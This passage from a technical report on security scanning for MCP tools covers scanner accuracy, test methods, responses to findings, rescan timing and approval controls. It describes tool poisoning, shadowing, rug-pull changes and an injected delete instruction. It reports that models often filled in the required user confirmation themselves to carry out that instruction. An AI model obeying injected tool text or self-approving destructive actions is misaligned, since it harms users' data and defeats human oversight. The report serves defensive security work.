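The YARA rules caught most of the malicious skills, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Their alerts were little more useful than those of Cisco's rules for MCP tools in King and colleagues' test, which had a recall of 15.9%. Adding a language model to Cisco's skill scanner did not reduce false alarms in this configuration. The study's own system did best, which is usually the case in papers that introduce a new system.

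On another set of skills, *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner, run locally, caught only 6.4% of the malicious ones, with a false positive rate of 0.8%, when only high-severity alerts counted. Including medium-severity alerts raised recall to 12.7% and the false positive rate to 2.5%. The choice of threshold explains part of the gap between 6.4% and 91%, and the rest probably comes from the different skills and configurations. A buyer who saw only one of the two studies would badly misjudge how the scanner might perform in the other.

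### How to test a scanner

Developers often publish small tests of their own scanners. Suppose that one reports 20 of 20 attacks caught and no false alarms on 42 harmless tools. The Wilson method, which the registry census also uses for its confidence intervals, gives simple limits for perfect results like these. With 95% confidence, the recall is at least

*n*/(*n* + 3.84),

where *n* is the number of attacks. For 20 attacks this is about 84%. The false positive rate is at most 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), where *n* is now the number of harmless tools. For 42 tools this is about 8%.

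These limits allow almost any precision. If one tool in 1,000 is bad, a scanner with a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 8% would be right in about 1% of its alerts. The developer's test cannot distinguish that scanner from a perfect one, which would be right every time. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need to scan about 3,800 harmless tools without a false alarm.

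The limits also assume that the test examples are typical of what the scanner will meet later. This is rarely true if the developer wrote both the rules and the attacks. An organisation that wants to know how a scanner will perform on its own tools can test it as follows:

1. **Define a correct alert.** Decide whether it means hostile text, an exploitable flaw or an actual attack, and whether to count tools, servers or sessions.
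2. **Collect harmless definitions.** Take them from the tools that the organisation uses, and include descriptions with firm instructions, such as which tool to call first.
3. **Plant faults in copies.** Alter some of these definitions and keep the originals in the test. A scanner that flags both versions has reacted to something other than the fault.
4. **Vary the attacks.** Use several wordings and put them in different fields. Keep some kinds of attack away from whoever adjusts the scanner.
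5. **Run the scanner as it will run in practice.** Record the version, the engines and the alert threshold, and count tools that it could not examine separately.
6. **Check what it did not flag.** Have two people label a sample of flagged and unflagged tools without seeing the scanner's results.
7. **Publish the counts.** Give the confidence intervals and the precision for a realistic share of bad tools.

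The planted faults in the third step make attacks much more common than they are in practice, so the last step recalculates precision with the formula from the first section.

The sixth step needs a fairly large sample because a few missed faults among 120 unflagged items can represent thousands in the whole collection, as in the registry census. If nobody can review a sample that large, the planted faults are better evidence of recall.

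The threshold in the fifth step can greatly change the result. Qwen3-80B, a language model that King and colleagues used as a detector, found 73.2% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 7.3%. When they required a false positive rate below 5%, it found only 0.7%. The model had given many sessions the same score, so no threshold could catch most of the attacks while keeping the false positive rate below 5%.

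A scanner that uses a language model should be tested several times, because a single run could make it look better or worse than it usually is. Zhao and colleagues found that AI-Infra-Guard's results were unstable because it uses a language model.

### Faults without an accuracy test

Of the three faults, only tampered definitions have had anything close to a proper accuracy test, and that evidence mainly covers instructions that were present during the scan. Pinning reliably detects changes to the fields it covers, but none of these studies measures how well a scanner or reviewer can tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

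None of them gives a separate recall or false positive rate for **shadowed tools** either. Zhao and colleagues include tool impersonation among the attacks on tool definitions but report one result for the whole category. The registry census has no class for shadowing, and its scanner examined one server at a time.

A proper test would need groups of servers that an agent uses together. Some groups should contain a copied tool or a description that redirects another server's tool. Others should contain innocent clashes, such as two services that both offer `create_issue`, and descriptions that refer to another tool for a good reason. Results for the two forms of shadowing should be reported separately, since a scanner could find every copied name and still miss every redirection. The groups should also vary in size, to show how quickly false alarms increase as servers are added.

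None of these studies tested how accurately scanners detect **request storms**. The nearest result is from King and colleagues, whose collection includes 109 sessions in which an attack used up computing resources. Averaged over ten detectors, such a session scored higher than a harmless one about 97% of the time. However, the detectors read records of finished sessions, and this ranking does not measure how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause. The low detection rates that Zhou and colleagues reported were for safety models and self-checks, not scanners or traffic monitors.

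An organisation could test a traffic monitor on its own logs. The tester would replay several weeks of normal calls, add request storms of different kinds and sizes, and count the false alarms per day. The test should also record how many calls the agent made, and how much they cost, before the alarm went off, because recall counts a storm as detected even if the alarm comes after 10,000 calls.

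## Acting on findings and deciding when to scan again

A changed hash or a duplicate name is a fact, though somebody still has to judge what it means. Suspected tool poisoning is a guess, because the scanner infers hostile intent from wording. How much of the response a team can automate depends on whether the finding is a fact or a guess, and on how much harm the tool could do while a person decides.

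### A response to each kind of finding

| Finding | What the scanner knows | Immediate action | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition differs from the approved one | The text has changed | Withhold the new version | A person compares the two texts |
| Endpoint has moved to another host | The address has changed | Suspend the server | The publisher confirms the move and the user consents again |
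| Two tools share a name | The names match | Add prefixes; hold a newcomer that copies a sensitive tool | A person compares publishers and descriptions |
| Suspected hidden instruction | The wording resembles an attack | Hold a new tool; suspend an approved one if it can do serious harm | A person reads the text and checks whether the tool needs it |
| Suspected flaw in the code | The code matches a pattern | None yet | An analysis of where the data goes, then a person |
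| Burst of identical calls | The agent made the calls | Stop further calls | The call log and the service's own records |
| Not examined | Nothing | Hold a new or changed tool | A completed scan |

A few findings have only one plausible explanation, so the scanner can block the tool without waiting for human review. Examples include a package hash that matches a known malicious release and invisible characters in an English description that decode to instructions.

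Kraishan recommends that alerts about command injection and overly broad permissions go through an analysis of how data moves through the program before a person reviews them. Most of the alerts Kraishan checked in these two classes were false, so sending them straight to a reviewer would waste much of that person's time.

Some scanners turn their findings into a verdict. *mception*, a scanner that is itself an MCP server, rates a server unsafe if it has any critical finding, a confirmed fault such as tool poisoning, or a score below 60. It recommends caution for a high-severity finding and labels a server it cannot fetch or examine "inconclusive", which is a useful verdict. Severity alone is a poor reason to block a tool, since most of the high-severity alerts in Cankurt's audit were false.

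### Blocking when the evidence is incomplete

When a check cannot reach a result, it can either fail closed and block the tool or fail open and let it through. MCPBundles' *How we score MCP server security* describes a scanner whose language model check fails open. If the model returns an error or takes longer than 25 seconds, the check reports no findings and the scanner publishes only what its fixed rules found. This is tolerable for a public directory of scores, but if a company used the same design to admit tools, a poisoned description that the rules missed would get through whenever the model was unavailable.

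Failing closed often does little harm, because many servers that a scanner can't reach no longer work for anyone. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of valid remote servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Failing closed does more harm if the server works and only the scanner has failed. A reasonable policy is to hold new and changed tools until a scan finishes, but let approved tools with unchanged definitions run for a limited time, such as a day, while the scanner retries.

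When a hash differs, the client doesn't have to disable the whole server. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) puts a proxy between the client and a local server. The proxy hides a suspended tool from the model, refuses calls to it with a stated reason, and leaves the server's other tools available. With a local server, the user can also return to the approved package. A client could instead continue to show the model the old definition. This would keep out poisoned text, but calls would still go to a server whose code may have changed too.

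When Chen and colleagues replaced some tools with altered versions, their check at the time of use reduced the number of corrupted calls from 93 (6.3%) to 20 (1.7%). But the check also blocked four of 59 tools on real servers, where they had found no sign of malice, so anyone who relied on one of those four would have lost it for no security benefit.

Automatically blocking tools suspected of poisoning would be more disruptive, because most such alerts are false when poisoned tools are rare. In an organisation with 200 approved tools, a scanner with a 2% false positive rate would disable about four harmless ones. This may be acceptable for tools that nobody uses yet. For tools in daily use, it makes more sense to suspend only flagged tools that can send data out, spend money or delete something, and to have a person read the other alerts soon.

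### One scan from start to finish

Suppose that a company's travel office has an agent with four servers. Mail is the company's own, Bookings belongs to a travel agency, and Weather is a public service. Notes is new and comes from an unknown publisher, so the scanner reads its definitions before the agent may use it. The morning scan also covers the previous day's call log, and reports the following:

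| Server | Finding | How the scanner found it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | The description of `get_forecast` has changed | Its hash differs from the approved one |
| Notes | The description of `save_note` may contain a hostile instruction | A language model flagged it |
| Mail and Bookings | Both servers offer a tool called `search` | The names are identical |
| Bookings | The agent called `pay_booking` four times in two minutes | The log shows the same arguments each time |

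The reviewer starts with the payments, because another call could spend more money. In the log, the first three calls timed out and the fourth returned a receipt. The reviewer suspends `pay_booking` and asks the travel agency how many payments it recorded. The agency recorded one, so its system evidently detected the repeats. The reviewer turns off automatic retries for payments and restores the tool, but still doesn't know why the calls timed out or whether the agency would also catch a repeat that arrived an hour later.

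Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes how a service can handle this safely, using the example of a request for dashboard access. If the response is lost, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number and creates no second request. A request for a different dashboard or level of access needs fresh confirmation. Under the same rule, the travel office's agent could repeat a payment request if the response was lost, but would need fresh confirmation to change the amount.

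The reviewer next reads the description of `save_note`, which contains an instruction to save a copy of every email the agent sends. The reviewer rejects the server because this instruction concerns another server's tool and applies even when nobody has asked for a note. No agent has used the server yet, so there are no earlier calls to investigate and nobody loses a tool they were using. The publisher may have meant to offer an email archive, so the finding doesn't prove malice, but the company doesn't want a stranger to have its emails whatever the motive.

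If the office had already been using Notes, the reviewer would also have to check the log for copied emails and, as with any removed server, have users start new conversations.

The shared name is easier to resolve. Both publishers are known, and one tool searches messages while the other searches hotels. The reviewer keeps both and adds a prefix to each. Cursor once added prefixes and then ignored them, so the reviewer also makes a harmless test call to check that each request reaches the right server. The model could still choose the wrong tool for a vague request such as "find the Rome reservation", which might be in an email or in the agency's system.

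The remaining finding concerns the weather tool, whose description now mentions wind speed but whose input schema is unchanged. The reviewer approves the new text and stores its hash. The comparison covers only the definition, and the operator of a remote server could have changed the code at the same time. The reviewer accepts that risk because the agent sends this server only place names and dates. The risk would be more serious if the changed tool were `pay_booking`.

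### How long a change can go unnoticed

If scans are *T* hours apart and a change is equally likely at any moment, the change goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average and *T* hours at most. The average is 12 hours for a daily scan and three and a half days for a weekly one. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a scan that runs at 04:00 on about ten servers and sends an alert for any new, changed or removed tool. If an operator changed a tool at 05:00, the agent could use the new version for 23 hours before the alert.

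More frequent scans shorten this gap. For tool definitions, a check at every listing removes it, because the client or gateway compares each new tool list with the approved one before the model receives it. Guarding against changes to the code behind an unchanged definition still requires the package pins and test calls described earlier.

Apollo MCP Server, which turns a company's predefined data queries into tools, shows why the check should be outside the server. *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10* (Lawrence, 2026), an audit by the company that makes the server, reports that an edit to a collection of these queries goes live within about a minute. Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* confirms that the server doesn't compare its live tools with an approved list or require approval before applying an update. Lawrence recommends comparing the tools with an approved list whenever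 their source changes, but an agent could receive the new version before a person finished checking it.

Most clients will not make the comparison themselves. Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP products in September 2026 and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six asked for approval again when a tool's input schema began to accept more than before. A gateway or proxy can make the comparison for them with little delay. The one Ameur and colleagues built added about 1.1 milliseconds to each listing and 0.5 to each call. Deciding whether a changed tool needed approval typically took 22 milliseconds, but 10.5 seconds in the worst case.

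### How many reviews to expect

Checking every listing finds changes sooner, but a person still has to review them. If *N* servers each change once every *D* days, there will be an average of *N*/*D* changes to review a day. Forty servers that each change every ten days would average four reviews a day, or 40 minutes of work at ten minutes each. Some days will have more. If the changes are independent, about one day in 20 will have eight or more, and a team with time for only four will fall behind or start approving changes without reading them.

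Ameur and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule affects this load. They collected 604 releases of 39 server packages from January 2025 to September 2026, with at most 20 per package, and compared each release with the next. These are the approvals that each rule would have requested for tools already in use:

| Rule | When the user has to approve | Approvals | Per update |
|---|---|---:|---:|
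| Pin name, description and schema | Any of them changes | 2,004 | 3.5 |
| Pin the input schema | The schema changes | 1,197 | 2.1 |
| SchemaCaps | The schema may give the agent new freedom | 645 | 1.1 |

The SchemaCaps rule approves a change automatically if the old schema already accepted every argument value that the new one accepts. It would ask the user about version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's machine. That version added an argument for choosing the program that interprets each command, and a restriction written for one interpreter may not hold for another. A compatibility test would have passed the update because every old call still worked.

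However, the rule ignores descriptions, so on its own it would pass a poisoned one. In the sample, 807 changes affected only the description or title, and a team using SchemaCaps would still need to scan that text for hidden instructions. Ameur and colleagues did not test how many of the 645 questions users would have found unnecessary, but they warn that so many could lead people to approve without thinking.

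Grouping changes by update also helps. One server in the sample added the same two arguments to 37 tools, which a person could judge in a single review. The sample contains 565 updates, so this grouping would have required at most 565 reviews under any of the rules, though some would have covered dozens of tools.

### When a result goes out of date

A scan result applies only to what the scanner read. On 6 September 2026, Schipper counted 43,583 current grades in MCP Observatory, 20,417 stale ones (28% of the total) and 8,010 that were "analyzer-pending". Servers in the index had published an average of 3,657 releases a day over the previous month, so a scanner has to work quickly to keep the stale share from growing.

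Bharti found a much smaller share of outdated results in a scanner that judges only the short server descriptions in the official registry. Of its 18,543 live verdicts, 747 (4.0%) concerned text that the registry no longer published. The difference is plausible because developers release new code far more often than they rewrite a server's description. Each count comes from the people who run that scanner, and neither covers live tool definitions.

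Expiry dates would have caught few of Bharti's outdated verdicts, since only 13 of the 747 had passed theirs. In 379 cases the verdict was out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Bharti's scanner now compares the hash of the text it judged with the hash of the current text and marks the verdict as stale if they differ. An unfavourable verdict stays unfavourable until a new scan replaces it. The scanner also does not judge any copy of the registry more than 24 hours old.

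A team can store every result with the hashes of what the scanner read, the scanner's version and the date, and repeat part of the scan after certain events:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A definition changes | The check for hidden instructions and for references to other tools |
| A package or container image changes | The source code scan and the test calls |
| The user adds a server | The comparison of names and references across all servers |
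| The scanner gets new rules | The scan of everything, including unchanged tools |
| The agent gets new permissions | The decisions that assumed the old ones |

The last row matches official advice. In May 2026, two US government agencies, CISA and the NSA, worked with partners abroad to publish guidance on AI agents. They ask organisations to know what an agent can reach before giving it access, and to revisit that inventory as its reach grows, according to Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*.

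A full rescan at regular intervals covers anything that these events miss. To rescan *N* servers every *C* days, the team must scan *N*/*C* a day, or about six for 40 servers on a weekly cycle. Rescanning only the servers that have changed most often works badly. In Bharti's data, the 5% of servers with the most past changes included only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later. New servers deserve more attention than a ranking by past changes would give them. In a group that Bharti followed from its arrival in the registry, changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

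### Checks for a build pipeline

*MCP Security Scanning* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026), an article for the build service Tenki, shows how to add Agent Scan to a build pipeline, which automatically tests each proposed code change and can reject it. The scan starts when a developer proposes a change to an MCP configuration file, and the build fails if the scanner reports a fault. This catches a bad server before the whole team gets it. If the operator of a remote server later changes a tool definition, no project file changes and the scan doesn't start, so Vazquez-Elsayed also recommends scheduled scans.

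The best checks for rejecting a build are fast, give the same answer each time and are rarely wrong. Comparing definitions with stored hashes and searching for identical names meet all three conditions, if the team has a list of accepted name clashes. Kraishan would also let two kinds of code finding stop a build, dependencies without a fixed version and login tokens passed on to another service, both of which were usually correct in the census. Problems flagged by a language model fit better in a report for a reviewer, because the same definition could pass in one run and fail in the next.

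The team should pin the scanner to a specific version too. Vazquez-Elsayed's example always downloads the latest version, so a build could fail only because the scanner's rules had changed. The build would also run a compromised release as soon as one appeared.

### Limiting the damage from a missed fault

Some faults will get past every scan, so other controls have to limit what a bad tool can do. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign each attack a main defence and a fallback. They describe the host, the application that contains the agent, as the last place where software can stop a call before the tool runs.

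Reducing the number of tools limits what an attacker can do. Vazquez-Elsayed gives the example of a company that turns all 30 functions of an existing service into tools when its agent needs only three. The other 27 might include ways to delete records or export data. Lawrence makes a similar point about Apollo's server, where a hostile instruction can trigger only the operations that the server offers. An attacker can still misuse those operations, so a tool that sends email remains dangerous even if it is the only one.

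**Narrower permissions** limit what each tool can reach. Apollo's server can require a separate permission for each operation, so a login token meant for one tool doesn't work for the others. This is optional, and someone has to maintain the list of permissions by hand. Without it, any token the server accepts can call every tool. Kovalsky describes the harm broad access can cause. In August 2025, attackers stole the login tokens of Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations.

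**Approval for consequential calls** lets a person stop a harmful call before it runs, but many applications don't ask for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 of them had no approval step for ordinary MCP calls, including 16 of the 25 applications. An estimated 90% of destructive tools on the servers, such as those that delete data or move money, had no confirmation of their own.

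Some servers try to ask the user for confirmation, but they need the application to display the question. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask by default before a destructive action. If the application cannot display the question, 30 of them proceed anyway, 100 accept a confirmation setting that the model can fill in itself, and 38 refuse. The researchers then hid an instruction to delete a second note in the results of a harmless tool. One of the five inexpensive models they tested never carried it out. The other four did so in 479 of 960 runs, and often supplied the confirmation themselves.

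Yao and colleagues also paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. That figure depends on the choice of applications, and falls to 47.5% when seven closed-source ones are included. They calculated that the 60.7% would drop to 5.4% if every application asked for approval before using any tool that its server had not labelled as read-only or non-destructive. However, users would also have to approve far more harmless calls. For tools that looked risky but were not destructive, the share of pairs requiring user approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

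If every destructive tool instead refused to run without an answer from the user, none would run unapproved, but 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal because the application can't display the question. Approval therefore works best when the application handles it. It also works best when limited to calls with serious consequences, so that people still read the requests. For the most dangerous calls, Biometric Update recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check.
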